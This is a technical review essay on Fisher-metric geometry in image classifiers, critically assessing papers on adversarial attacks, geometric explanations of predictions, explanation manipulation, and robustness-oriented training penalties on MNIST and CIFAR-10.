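Tron and colleagues write in their abstract that the two-step method is more efficient at all sizes, but this is true only compared with the single step. On MNIST, the two-step method beats AutoAttack at the smallest sizes, and the two are almost equal at the largest. In the middle of the range, AutoAttack does better, by up to about 6 points for a version of the network with sigmoid neurons. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack leads between sizes 0.4 and 1.2.

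The lead at small sizes is puzzling, because an attack that can take a hundred small steps should rarely do worse than one that takes a single step. On the sigmoid network at size 0.5, even the single step changed 12.6% of predictions, compared with 11.0% for AutoAttack. One possible explanation is that AutoAttack keeps every pixel between black and white, while the published two-step algorithm has no such limit and can, for example, push the pixels of a black background below the value for black. If so, the two methods searched different sets of images, and the small lead is weak evidence about geometry.

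Tron and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would give their method a hundred steps too. That is reasonable for comparing step counts, but much less so for comparing computation. On MNIST, computing the metric twice takes twenty backward passes, enough for about twenty steps of an ordinary gradient attack, which needs one pass per step.

The most useful comparison would be with an ordinary gradient attack that takes two steps of the same lengths and recomputes the derivatives at the midpoint, but doesn't use the Fisher metric. If its gain over a single gradient step were just as large, the benefit would come from recomputing the derivatives. Tron and colleagues compare their method only with the single step and AutoAttack, so they can't rule this out. They also don't report whether the second step helped most on the images where the direction turned most, which would test the role of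 curvature more directly.

### Do ReLU networks have the curvature?

Within each region of a ReLU network, the transverse leaves are flat, so their extrinsic curvature is zero. They bend only at the folds between regions, where the second derivatives needed for R don't exist. The folds have zero volume, but a path of length 1.5 can cross many of them.

The most sensitive direction can turn even without a fold. Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, and three classes, A, B and C, with logits ln 8, x and y. At (0, 0), the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The most sensitive direction there is (1, −1), which raises B and lowers C. After a step of 1.62 in this direction, C's probability is only 0.03. Lowering it further barely changes the output, so the most sensitive direction has turned by more than 40° and points almost straight along x. The two-step method changes the prediction from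 A to B with a total length of 2.7, but a single step of that length doesn't.

The logits in this example are linear and the transverse leaf is the whole flat plane, so the turn comes entirely from softmax, which reweights the classes as their probabilities change. This also happens inside every region of a ReLU network with at least three classes, so the gain on MNIST doesn't require curved leaves.

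The sigmoid network, like the one Tron and Fioresi tested, may have no transverse leaves whose curvature could explain the gain, although its kernel leaves exist and can bend. Its largest gain in the published tables is 4.4 points, compared with 5.2 for the ReLU network. If smoothly curved leaves were the main cause, we would expect the sigmoid network to gain more, but with only one network of each type, this is weak evidence against that explanation.

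A network's most sensitive direction changes enough over these distances that it is worth measuring again away from the original image. A single measurement at the original image can make the network seem more robust than it is. An explanation based on this direction may also change between nearly identical images.

In his thesis, Tron (2025) repeats the conclusion that the curvature of the transverse leaves can improve attacks. He also uses Cartan's moving frames, sets of basis vectors that vary from point to point, to compute the metric's connection and curvature efficiently. His defence slides compare the two-step method with the same two alternatives as the article. They also list training networks to have low curvature as a possible application, but give no results for it.

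Low curvature alone would not make a network robust. If the leaves were straighter, a single measurement would be reliable over longer distances, but the decision boundary could still be just as close to the input. Guaranteeing a minimum distance to the boundary requires a proven limit on how fast the output or its derivatives can change. Curvature-based certificates use such a limit.

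## Can geometric tools explain a single prediction?

For an image from the Airbus runway camera, the direction in which the network is most sensitive is a list of 50,176 numbers. This is a kind of explanation, but few people could use it in that form. Someone investigating a wrong prediction would rather know which other classes were close, which pixels mattered, or what realistic change to the scene would have changed the answer.

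### Which other classes are close?

A moving frame is a set of basis vectors that turn with the curve or surface they belong to, such as the directions forwards, left and up on a railway line. Élie Cartan developed the idea into a general method for calculating curvature. In *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds*, Tron, Fioresi and colleagues (2024) build a frame for the transverse leaves from the gradients of the class probabilities. The gradient of p_a, written e_a, is the direction that raises the probability of class a fastest. Where the rank is C − 1, any C − 1 of these gradients form a basis.

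The frame condenses the pullback Fisher metric into a table with one row and one column per class. The entry for classes a and b is

M_ab = e_aᵀ G_x e_b.

A large entry at (a, a) means a step along e_a changes the output a lot. A negative entry at (a, b) suggests that raising the probability of a will lower that of b. In the earlier logistic example with p = 0.9, the two gradients are (0.27, 0.36) and (−0.27, −0.36), and the table is [0.456, −0.456; −0.456, 0.456].

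For one handwritten 2, the largest entries in the table belong to the classes 2 and 3, with a negative entry between them, and the 2 does look like part of a 3. Another 2 has a loop at the bottom, and its table indicates 8 as the alternative. On CIFAR-10, the table for one dog indicates "cat" as the alternative, with a small positive entry between "cat" and "horse", so a step towards "cat" should also make "horse" slightly more likely. The network could reclassify another dog as a cat or a frog, which Tron and colleagues attribute to the green cloth around its neck.

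These readings are sensible, but they are the researchers' own interpretations of a few images. The paper also lists the extreme entries for six images from each collection, and in all twelve cases they have nearly the same pattern as in the logistic example. For one CIFAR-10 image, they are 0.897 for "frog", 0.897 for "bird" and −0.897 between the two. These entries therefore do little more than identify two classes. Those may often be the two classes with the highest output probabilities, but the paper doesn't make this comparison.

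The table can be better than the probabilities for finding the closest alternative, though. Suppose the classes A, B and C have logits 0, x − 2 and 10y − 3. At the origin, their probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. B is the second most probable class, but C is the closest alternative, because y has to rise by only 0.3 for C to overtake A, while x has to rise by 2 for B to do so. The table's diagonal entries are 0.50, 0.01 and 0.65, and C's is correctly larger than B's.

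It fails when the network is more confident. If C's logit is 100y − 20 instead, C is even closer, at y = 0.2. But its probability at the origin is only about 2 × 10⁻⁹. For an unlikely class, the diagonal entry shrinks with the cube of the probability, so C's entry is below 10⁻¹⁸, while B's is about 0.001. Very small entries are common in practice. Among the six CIFAR-10 images, the largest entry in the table ranges from 1.7 × 10⁻²⁵ to 0.90.

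A more direct estimate divides the gap between two logits by the length of the difference between their gradients. In the last example this gives distances of 2 for B and 0.2 for C, which are exact because the logits are linear. In a deep network it would be an approximation, but computing it takes no more backward passes than computing the table.

Most of the paper is about calculating the curvature of the leaves. Inside each region of a ReLU network, the logits have no second derivatives, so Tron and colleagues can write the second derivatives of the probabilities in terms of first derivatives. Their formulas also avoid dividing by tiny probabilities. But they use only the table in their experiments and leave curvature for future work. Curvature probably wouldn't help to explain a prediction, because wherever the rank is C − 1, the leaves have the curvature of the same sphere in every network.

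### Which pixels mattered?

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction. A popular method is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017. The user chooses a baseline image without any content, usually a black one, and a path γ from the baseline x̄ to the actual image x. If f is the network's score for one class, the attribution of pixel i is

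A_i = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(γ(t)) γᵢ′(t) dt.

This adds up how much the score changes because of pixel i as the image moves along the path. The attributions of all pixels always add up to f(x) − f(x̄), a property called completeness. Integrated gradients uses the straight path, for which γᵢ′ is xᵢ − x̄ᵢ.

But the path affects how the pixels share the credit. For f = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the straight path gives x₁ and x₂ ½ each. If x₁ rises first, f stays at 0 until x₂ rises, so x₂ gets all the credit. If x₂ rises first, x₁ gets all of it. All three attributions satisfy completeness.

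With a black baseline, the straight path gives no credit to any pixel that is black in the image, because that pixel never changes. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) shows a photograph of black jets for which integrated gradients treats the jets as unimportant, although the network is meant to recognise them. A curved path can give a black pixel credit by brightening it and darkening it again, but the pixel may not deserve that credit. For example, if f = x₁x₂, the path from (0, 0) through (1, 0) and (1, 1) to (0, 1) gives x₁ an attribution of −1 and x₂ an attribution of 1, even though f is zero at both ends.

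Researchers have therefore looked for a principled way to choose the path. A geodesic is a natural candidate, but using one requires choosing a metric.

On a straight path from a black image to a photograph, the whole photograph fades in at once. The classifier's output settles early, and its gradients along the rest of the path are mostly noise. In *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) instead choose the path using a metric derived from the data. They train a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses each image into a short latent code and a decoder network turns codes back into images. If J is the decoder's Jacobian, JᵀJ is a metric on the codes that measures how much the decoded pixels change as the code changes. They find the shortest path under this metric between the codes of the black image and the photograph, decode it into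 a series of images, and integrate the classifier's gradients along that series. In one example, the area around a dog's nose appears first and the rest of the dog follows.

They compared this with the straight path and two variants of it, one starting from a blurred image and one averaging over noisy copies. Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict the change in the score when someone perturbs the image. Maximum sensitivity measures how much the attributions can change when the image changes slightly. Lower values are better for both measures.

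| Method | Sensitivity, pets | Infidelity, pets | Sensitivity, flowers | Infidelity, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path | 0.87 | 7.65 | 0.74 | 15.26 |
| Blurred start | 0.75 | 6.41 | 0.67 | 12.19 |
| Noisy copies | 0.42 | 4.30 | 0.38 | 9.81 |
| Decoder geodesic | 0.17 | 1.86 | 0.21 | 3.46 |

The improvement is large, but it may not come from the geodesic. Zaher and colleagues show pictures from an earlier method that uses straight lines between latent codes, but they don't include that method in these scores. For one flower or pet in the pictures, its result looks much like theirs. An autoencoder also removes noise by itself, so straight lines between codes might score almost as well.

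They also trained their classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original photographs. An engineer who wants to explain a network already trained on camera images would first have to retrain it on reconstructions, and the explanation would then apply to the retrained network, not the original.

Salek and Enguehard avoid this by taking the metric from the network they want to explain. They give a step v the length |∇f · v|, so the length of a path is the total amount by which the score rises and falls along it. No path from x̄ to x is shorter than |f(x) − f(x̄)|, and every path along which the score never reverses direction has exactly this length. In the example with f = x₁x₂, the straight path and the two paths along the sides of the square are all shortest paths, but they give three different attributions, so the metric doesn't determine which one is right.

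They also propose a new requirement, that the absolute values of the attributions add up to |f(x) − f(x̄)|, and state a theorem that a path meets it exactly when it is a geodesic. The theorem is false as stated. For f = 2x₁ − x₂, every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives attributions of 2 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 3, but f changes by only 1, so no path meets the requirement. The proof assumes that a geodesic always follows the gradient, which from (0, 0) leads along (2, −1) and never reaches (1, 1). It also isn't clear that this property is desirable. In this example x₂ lowers the score, and an investigator would want to know about evidence against a prediction.

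For photographs, Salek and Enguehard start with the straight path and bend it away from places where the score is steep, with a penalty for straying too far. They acknowledge that this is a heuristic, and it doesn't compute geodesics. They tested it on 100 photographs by covering the pixels with the largest attributions and measuring how far the predicted probability fell. Their method's summary score was 0.27, compared with 0.21 for the straight path and 0.16 for a random choice of pixels. It took about 14 minutes per photograph, compared with about a second for the straight path, which is why the paper gives no confidence intervals. I think this is decent evidence that avoiding steep places helps on this test, but not much evidence about geodesics.

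The two metrics can also give different explanations. Salek and Enguehard argue that a path through realistic images can hide flaws in what a network has learned. Suppose a runway classifier had learned to recognise vehicles by a compression artefact. An autoencoder that smoothed the artefact away would also remove it from the explanation. A path that depends only on the classifier would keep the artefact, but pass through images that no camera could produce.

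Other researchers have changed the baseline instead of the path. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that picks the baseline so that the attributions lie along the data manifold. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) recommends that researchers report which metric they used, because two metrics can lead to different explanations even when the classifiers perform similarly.

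### What realistic change would alter the answer?

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to an input that would have changed the prediction. If "small" means small in Euclidean distance between pixels, the result is usually an adversarial example, which looks the same as the original and explains nothing to a person. A more useful counterfactual would change something recognisable, such as the position of an aircraft. One way to find one is to search the latent codes of a generative model, using a metric that measures realistic change.

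Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues (2021), in *Pulling back information geometry*, obtain such a metric by pulling the Fisher metric back through the decoder. Their decoder outputs a probability distribution over images instead of a single image. Earlier theory worked only for normal distributions, and they extended it to a wide range of others. In the normal case, the decoder gives pixel i a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ. The squared length of a small step in the latent space is then

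Σ [(change in μᵢ)² + 2(change in σᵢ)²] / σᵢ²,

which is the formula that *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration* (2026) uses, written out pixel by pixel.

The second term can keep a path close to the data if the decoder becomes less certain where it had no training examples. For example, a decoder for the runway alignment system would produce images of 8 × 16 = 128 pixels. If every standard deviation rises tenfold at the edge of the data, crossing that edge adds a length of at least √(2 × 128) × ln 10, or about 37, so leaving and returning adds at least about 74. The shortest path will therefore stay among realistic images if some route through them is shorter than that. Otherwise, a detour through unrealistic images could be shorter, because movement adds little length where the standard deviations are large. So the method depends on a well-calibrated decoder,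 and the metric takes a lot of computation for a large one.

To find a counterfactual, one can encode the image, search for the nearest code whose decoded image gets a different class, and decode the points along the geodesic to show the change step by step. Over short distances, matrix algebra is enough. Let H be the decoder's metric, w the gradient of the difference between two logits, and m the gap that has to close. The shortest step is then

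m H⁻¹w / (wᵀH⁻¹w).

Suppose the latent code has two numbers, and the first changes the image ten times as much as the second, so H = [100, 0; 0, 1]. Let w = (3, 4) and m = 2.197, as in the logistic example. The shortest Euclidean step is (0.26, 0.35), which has a length of 2.66 under H. The shortest step under H is (0.004, 0.55), which has a length of 0.55. Both steps just reach the boundary, but the second changes the image about a fifth as much.

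The search can find only changes that the decoder can produce. If the decoder's training images never showed a person on the runway, the search won't find that adding one would change the prediction. The classifier may also respond differently to the decoded image and the original, so users should first check that both get the same prediction.

Particle physicists have started to use a local version of this idea. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce sprays of particles called jets, and physicists want to know what kind of particle started each one. In *The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification*, Kuntz, Plehn and colleagues (2026) attach a classifier to the latent space of a variational autoencoder. At a given latent code, they compute the top eigenvector of the classifier's Fisher metric, which is the direction in which the classifier's output changes fastest. The decoder's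 derivative in that direction then shows which features of the input change.

They illustrate the method with artificial 1s and 7s that differ in the length of the top line and the angle of the vertical line. They then apply it to distinguishing quark jets from gluon jets, and to a three-way task that includes jets from top quarks and Z bosons. For that task, they relate the geometry to familiar quantities such as the jet's mass. A physicist can check an explanation in terms of mass against theory, which would be much harder with a map of important pixels.

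However, the top eigenvector depends on the latent coordinates, just as the most sensitive direction depended on whether altitude was in metres or feet. Measuring steps with the decoder's metric H would fix this. If F is the classifier's Fisher metric, the top eigenvector of H⁻¹F gives the same change in features in any latent coordinates. This matrix is Puechmorel's Θ with H as the input metric, and this is perhaps the best use of Θ so far.

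Kuntz and colleagues also go beyond the metric. The metric treats a step and its reverse alike, and the leading correction comes from the Amari–Chentsov tensor, which for a single coordinate is

C = Σ pₖ (derivative of ln pₖ)³.

In the logistic example, C is −0.072 when the logit z is the coordinate. For a change s in the logit, the metric alone gives an estimate of 0.0113 for both the step towards the boundary and the step away from it. Adding Cs³/6 changes these estimates to 0.0128 and 0.0098, respectively; the exact values are 0.0129 and 0.0099. In *Information Geometry of Learned Latent Representations*, a conference talk on the same project, Schosser, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) use this tensor for a coordinate-independent measure of how well classes are separated.

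### Changing the explanation but not the answer

An explanation is of little use to an investigator if an invisible change to the image can replace it with another. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that this is possible. They searched for a small change to an image x that would bring its explanation h close to a chosen target while keeping the network's output g nearly the same. For this, they minimised

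‖h(x′) − target‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

over altered images x′, where γ sets the relative importance of the two goals. They could give a picture of a dog the explanation that belonged to a picture of a cat. In another example, the explanation was a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated".

They tested six explanation methods, including integrated gradients, on a standard photo classifier, using 100 images for each method. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. The attack also worked on three other networks. It would probably work on Tron and colleagues' table too, because the table depends on gradients, which can change a lot while the probabilities stay the same.

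The reason is geometric. The inputs with the same probability for the predicted class form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short move along it turns the gradient a long way. On a circle of radius 0.1, for example, moving 0.05 along the circle turns the perpendicular direction by half a radian, or about 29°. (Puechmorel's rotation rate, which picked out badly drawn digits, measures a similar turn.)

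Dombrowski and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let h be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let x and x′ be two nearby inputs on the same surface. Then

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ |λ_max| d(x, x′) ≤ βC d(x, x′).

Here d is the length of the shortest path along the surface, and λ_max is the greatest curvature of the surface in the neighbourhood. The network must use softplus neurons, ln(1 + exp(βt))/β, which are close to ReLU neurons when β is large. The constant C (not the tensor above) depends on the weights and on a lower bound for the length of the gradient.

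This guarantee is proven, but it covers only the explanation. It assumes that the output stays the same, so it doesn't protect against a changed prediction. It also uses distance along the surface, which can be much longer than the Euclidean distance between the images, so limiting the perturbation's size isn't enough to apply it.

The constant C is also likely to be very large for deep networks, because the proof multiplies the sizes of the weight matrices, where size means the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If sixteen layers each had a weight matrix of size 10, C would be at least 10¹⁶. Two vectors of length 1 can never differ by more than 2, so the bound would be useless except for extremely small changes. The paper reports no numerical values for C.

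The theorem led to a practical defence. Since the bound shrinks with β, Dombrowski and colleagues replace the ReLU neurons with softplus neurons of low β when they compute the explanation, but leave the predicting network unchanged. The smoothing largely restored the original explanations of manipulated images. It also made new attacks harder when the attacker knew about it, and it needed only one forward and one backward pass. The drawback is that the explanation describes a smoother network than the one that made the prediction.

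Zaher and colleagues tested their geodesic paths against the same kind of manipulation. They compared the explanations before and after the attack with a similarity index that is 1 for identical images. On the pet photographs, the index was 0.36 to 0.48 for straight paths and 0.86 to 0.91 for geodesics. But they had designed the attacks to fool the straight path, and they warn that new attacks could target their own method. Until someone tries one, these figures show mainly that attacks on straight paths don't transfer well to geodesics.

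### What does "faithful" mean in these tests?

Researchers usually call an explanation faithful if it describes what the network actually does, but they measure this in very different ways. Zaher and colleagues test whether the explanation predicts how the score changes under perturbations. Salek and Enguehard test whether removing the pixels it identifies lowers the predicted probability. Pixels are removed by covering them, which creates strange images, so the covering itself may cause some of the drop.

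Salek and Enguehard also use a measure called purity on an artificial dataset with two features and two classes. They add up the absolute attributions for each point and check whether the points with the highest totals belong to the class the network is supposed to recognise. Purity doesn't measure whether the credit went to the right feature. An explanation that always gave the first feature all the credit would do very well, because its total would equal the change in the score.

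A method can be stable without explaining anything. If it returned the same picture for every image, its maximum sensitivity would be zero and no attack could change its output. Agreement with human intuition can also mislead. If a network confused dogs with trucks because of a flaw in its training data, a faithful table would point to "truck", and a reader might dismiss it as a bad explanation.

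None of these four groups reports a trial with engineers, pilots or accident investigators. They judged the explanations by formula or by inspecting them themselves. A useful trial would start with a known fault, such as a runway classifier deliberately trained to rely on a mark in the corner of the image. Some engineers would get the geometric explanation and others only the output probabilities or a straight-path attribution, and the researchers would record who found the fault and how long it took. Salek and Enguehard suggest debugging and safety-critical review as uses that could justify 14 minutes of computation per image, and a trial like this could test that claim.

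## Does training for a better-behaved metric make a network more robust?

The pullback Fisher metric depends on a network's weights, so training can change it. Zhao and colleagues found that predictions tend to be fragile where the metric's top eigenvalue is large. An obvious defence is to add a penalty on this eigenvalue to the training loss.

### Suppressing the largest eigenvalue

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher*, started from this idea but simplified it until little of the pullback metric was left. They replaced G_x, the metric on the pixels, with the Fisher metric on the output probabilities, whose matrix has the entries 1/pᵢ on its diagonal. They then replaced the largest eigenvalue with the trace, which can't be smaller. If the original loss is the usual cross-entropy and y is the correct class,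 the network minimises

−ln p_y + μ Σ 1/pᵢ,

where μ sets the strength of the penalty.

Using the trace is harmless, but dropping the pixels also drops the Jacobian, the only part of G_x that describes how the output responds to the input. In the earlier logistic network, the penalty ranks inputs in the wrong order. At the decision boundary, Σ 1/pᵢ is at its minimum of 4, while the top eigenvalue of G_x is at its maximum of 6.25. Where p = 0.9, the sum rises to 11.1 and the eigenvalue falls to 2.25.

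In effect, the penalty discourages confident predictions, because 1/pᵢ grows without limit as any probability pᵢ approaches zero. With ten classes and μ = 0.02, a value that Shen and colleagues used on MNIST, the loss is lowest when the network gives the correct class a probability of about 0.31 and each other class about 0.077.

Label smoothing has the same effect. It trains the network towards a probability of 1 − α + α/C for the correct class and α/C for each of the others, instead of 1 and 0. Setting α = 0.77 gives the same ideal output as above, and every μ has a matching α. Shi-Garrier therefore calls the two methods equivalent. Shen and colleagues call them similar, which is more accurate, because the two losses differ when the output isn't ideal.

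A network can lower such a penalty without becoming more robust. Halving all its logits always lowers Σ 1/pᵢ but doesn't change any predicted class or decision boundary.

The experiments fit this. They suggest that the defence protects mainly against the attack it was designed for. On MNIST, Shen and colleagues attacked their network along the top eigenvector with a large perturbation, of Euclidean size 6. Fewer than 10% of the images fooled it, and its accuracy on unaltered images was still 98.8%, but other one-step attacks of the same size fooled it on more than 60%. When Shi-Garrier tested the method with AutoAttack at a size of only 1.5, the defended network classified 1.7% of the images correctly, compared with 35.7% for an ordinary network. A different penalty strength might do better.

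### Penalising the Fisher–Rao distance

Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, penalise the change in the output over a finite distance, so they don't need the approximation for small steps. Their method, FIRE, minimises

−ln p_y(x) + λ max d²(p(x), p(x′)),

where the maximum is over all altered images x′ within an allowed distance of x, and d is the Fisher–Rao distance, 2 arccos Σ √(pᵢ(x)pᵢ(x′)).

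Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a deep network. Picot and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image in small steps to increase d and moves it back whenever it leaves the allowed range. FIRE is therefore a kind of adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images.

An earlier method, TRADES, is almost the same as FIRE but uses the KL divergence instead of d². For small changes in the output, the divergence is about half of d², so the two methods differ mainly when an attack succeeds by a wide margin. FIRE gives less weight to those images than TRADES does. Suppose the output for the clean image is (0.9, 0.1). If an attack lowers the first probability to 0.001, the divergence is 5.9 and half of d² is 3.0. If it lowers it to one in a million, the divergence rises to 12.1 but half of d² only to 3.1.

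Picot and colleagues trained both methods five times on each dataset and tested them with AutoAttack. The allowed change per pixel was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255, or about 0.03, on the others:

| Images | Clean accuracy, TRADES | Clean accuracy, FIRE | Under attack, TRADES | Under attack, FIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 99.2% | 94.3% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.8% | 86.0% | 50.5% | 51.5% |
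| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 59.6% | 61.0% | 25.9% | 26.4% |

The gains are small, and the metric may not be the reason for them. FIRE used λ = 12 and TRADES used 6. Since the divergence is half of d² for small changes, FIRE's penalty was four times as strong for those changes. Picot and colleagues sensibly chose 12 to bring the clean accuracies close together, but a fairer test would vary both strengths and compare the whole trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. In a second comparison on CIFAR-10, TRADES reached 52.1% under attack, more than FIRE, but its clean accuracy was only 84.8%.

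The FIRE paper also studies a linear classifier for two Gaussian clouds of points. As λ varied, FIRE reached every optimal compromise between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, while TRADES missed some. The evidence is a plot for one choice of clouds, although the paper's introduction calls it a proof.

FIRE trained about 20% faster on CIFAR-10 than the method that uses the KL divergence, taking 11 hours instead of almost 14. Picot and colleagues presume this is because their formula takes five operations and the KL divergence takes six. That seems unlikely, because these operations act on ten probabilities, while every training step runs a 34-layer network many times. The cause is more likely some other difference between the two programs.

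### Preserving lengths up to a scale

*Adversarial Robustness with Partial Isometry* (Shi-Garrier, Bouaynaya and Delahaye, 2024) starts from a condition that guarantees a stable prediction. Let δ be the Fisher–Rao distance from the output at x to the nearest output with a different predicted class. The pullback length of any path from x equals the Fisher length of the path that the output follows, so an input with a different prediction must be at least δ away from x in the pullback metric. If the Euclidean ball of radius ε around x lies inside the pullback ball of radius δ, no change smaller than ε can alter the prediction.

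This condition is exact, but checking it would require the pullback distance to every point of the Euclidean ball. Shi-Garrier and colleagues turn it into a training penalty through a series of replacements:

1. They compare the balls only to first order, using the metric at x. The condition becomes vᵀG_xv ≤ δ² for every step v of length up to ε, so the top eigenvalue must not exceed δ²/ε².
2. They assume that the Jacobian has its full rank, C − 1.
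3. They turn the inequality into an equality, so that all C − 1 non-zero eigenvalues should be δ²/ε². The network then preserves lengths, up to the scale δ/ε, in every direction perpendicular to the kernel. This is the "partial isometry".
4. They replace δ, which is awkward to compute, with the distance from the output to the point where all classes are equally probable.
5. They add the remaining mismatch to the loss as a penalty, ‖PJJᵀPᵀ − (δ²/ε²)I‖/(C − 1)², multiplied by a small weight.

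In the penalty, J is the Jacobian of the first C − 1 probabilities, PᵀP is their Fisher matrix and I is the identity matrix. Like the small matrix AAᵀ earlier, PJJᵀPᵀ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as G_x.

The first replacement already removes the guarantee, as Shi-Garrier and colleagues acknowledge. In the logistic network at p = 0.9, δ is 0.93 and the top eigenvalue is 2.25, so the first-order condition holds for every ε up to 0.62, even though the decision boundary is only 0.44 away.

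Using the distance to the centre is also unsafe because it overstates the distance to the nearest change of class. For a nearly certain prediction among ten classes, the nearest change of class is at a Fisher–Rao distance of about 1.57, while the centre is at 2.50. The allowed eigenvalue is therefore about two and a half times too high.

The equality needs more justification, since an eigenvalue below the limit doesn't reduce safety at that image. Shi-Garrier and colleagues describe the equality as the limiting case of the inequality, but with three or more classes, that case only requires the largest eigenvalue to reach the limit. Their better reason is that the equality gave more robustness in their experiments.

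This probably has to do with plateaus. On MNIST, they chose ε = 5.6, which covers every change of up to 0.2 per pixel. For a confident prediction, the target eigenvalue is then about 0.2. Tron and Fioresi measured a median top eigenvalue of 0.0008 in an ordinary MNIST network, so the penalty would make such a network more sensitive at a typical digit. But the output has to move a Fisher–Rao distance of about 1.57 before the prediction changes. If it hardly moves near the image, it has to move quickly somewhere else, possibly a short distance away. A steady slope would put the boundary at least 3.5 away, though the penalty applies only at the training images, so the slope can still vary between them.

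A radius of 5.6 is also impossible for many images. Two MNIST digits are about 10 apart on average, and if two digits of different classes are less than 11.2 apart, the network can't be right everywhere within 5.6 of both, because the two regions overlap.

### How well does it work?

Shi-Garrier and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary network, adversarial training and three other defences. Distillation trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. The Jacobian penalty keeps the derivatives small but treats the space of outputs as Euclidean. Eigenvalue suppression is the method of Shen and colleagues. These are the accuracies on MNIST under AutoAttack, averaged over ten runs:

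| Training | Clean | Euclidean size 1.5 | 0.15 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.0% | 35.7% | 10.4% |
| Partial isometry | 96.5% | 43.4% | 22.2% |
| Distillation | 98.8% | 35.4% | 9.6% |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 38.7% | 13.3% |
| Eigenvalue suppression | 98.8% | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| Adversarial training | 99.0% | 73.3% | 95.4% |

(The journal article gives the sizes as 0.15 and 1.5 respectively. Shi-Garrier's thesis has them as above, which must be right, since a change of 1.5 per pixel could turn any image into any other.)

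Partial isometry improves robustness more than any other method that doesn't train on attacked images. But the network still misclassifies most of the images under attack, even though both attack sizes are well inside the penalty's target radius of 5.6. Its clean accuracy is also 2.5 points lower than with the Jacobian penalty. A stronger Jacobian penalty might have given as much robustness for the same loss of accuracy, so the table doesn't show that the Fisher metric caused the improvement.

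Adversarial training does much better than partial isometry in both columns and loses almost no clean accuracy. It leads by 30 points even under the Euclidean attack, although Shi-Garrier and colleagues trained it against per-pixel changes and designed partial isometry for Euclidean ones. Partial isometry trains faster than adversarial training, but it still takes almost six times as long as ordinary training.

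On CIFAR-10, they used a different test. They made the altered images by running PGD on a second, undefended network of the same design, and then showed these images to each defended network:

| Training | Clean | 4/255 per pixel | 8/255 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Partial isometry | 76.9% | 40.2% | 39.7% |
| Distillation | 85.0% | 7.5% | 3.4% |
| Jacobian penalty | 86.2% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
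| Eigenvalue suppression | 90.0% | 9.7% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | 80.8% | 68.8% | 66.6% |

The article says that the method increases robustness while "maintaining the desired accuracy", but here it lowers clean accuracy by 16 points. Adversarial training is better in every column.

An attack made for another network is also a lenient test, because it doesn't search for the weak spots of the network under test. Doubling the allowed change lowered the accuracy of partial isometry by only half a point, which suggests that the extra change was badly aimed. The 66.6% for adversarial training is suspiciously high too. In the comparison by Picot and colleagues, AutoAttack searched each network directly at the same size, and the adversarially trained networks scored between 44% and 53% without extra training images. With half a million extra images, FIRE reached 60.0%. (Those figures are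 from 2021–22, and later methods have probably improved on them.)

*Isometric representations in neural networks improve robustness* tests a related idea, penalizing a network for distorting distances between images of the same class. A stronger penalty made the network much more robust to the single-step fast gradient sign attack. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 84.8% without the penalty to 86.8% with a weak one, but fell to 79.3% with a stronger one and to 25.4% with the strongest.

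### Why surviving an attack is not a proof

Attacks that follow the gradient can miss harmful images when a network's output is flat, as may have happened with Nayebi and Ganguli's saturated networks. Shi-Garrier's thesis lists other ways a defence can hide its gradient, such as adding operations with no useful derivative, transforming the input at random, or chaining so many layers that the gradient vanishes. Carlini and Wagner used a better attack to break distillation, which had once looked like a strong defence. In the MNIST table, distillation is no better than ordinary training.

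The results for partial isometry show how much the choice of attack matters. The article claims that partial isometry is more robust than adversarial training against large changes, based on the earlier MNIST test. In that test, PGD reduced the ordinary network to 50% accuracy at a change of 0.2 per pixel, the adversarially trained network at 0.325, and the partial isometry network at 0.4. But AutoAttack, at only 0.15 per pixel, reduced partial isometry to 22% and the ordinary network to 10%. The two tests used separately trained networks, with clean accuracies of 94.0% and 96.5% for partial isometry, but this can hardly explain such a gap, so PGD must have missed many harmful images.

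The attack could struggle with large changes because it took 40 steps of 0.01, so it could move a pixel by 0.4 only if every step went in the same direction. The network in the comparison was also trained only against changes of up to 0.2. Picot and colleagues adversarially trained networks against changes of up to 0.3, and these still classified 94% of MNIST images correctly under AutoAttack with the same limit. So the claimed advantage over adversarial training doesn't hold up.

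One way to test an attack is to increase the allowed change until no network could succeed. A change of 0.5 per pixel can turn every image into the same grey square, so accuracy on MNIST should drop to about one in ten. If accuracy stays well above that, the attack is failing.

Adversarial training can also be misleading, because it prepares a network for a particular kind and size of attack. Shi-Garrier and colleagues report that their adversarially trained network lost accuracy faster under random Gaussian noise than an undefended one did.

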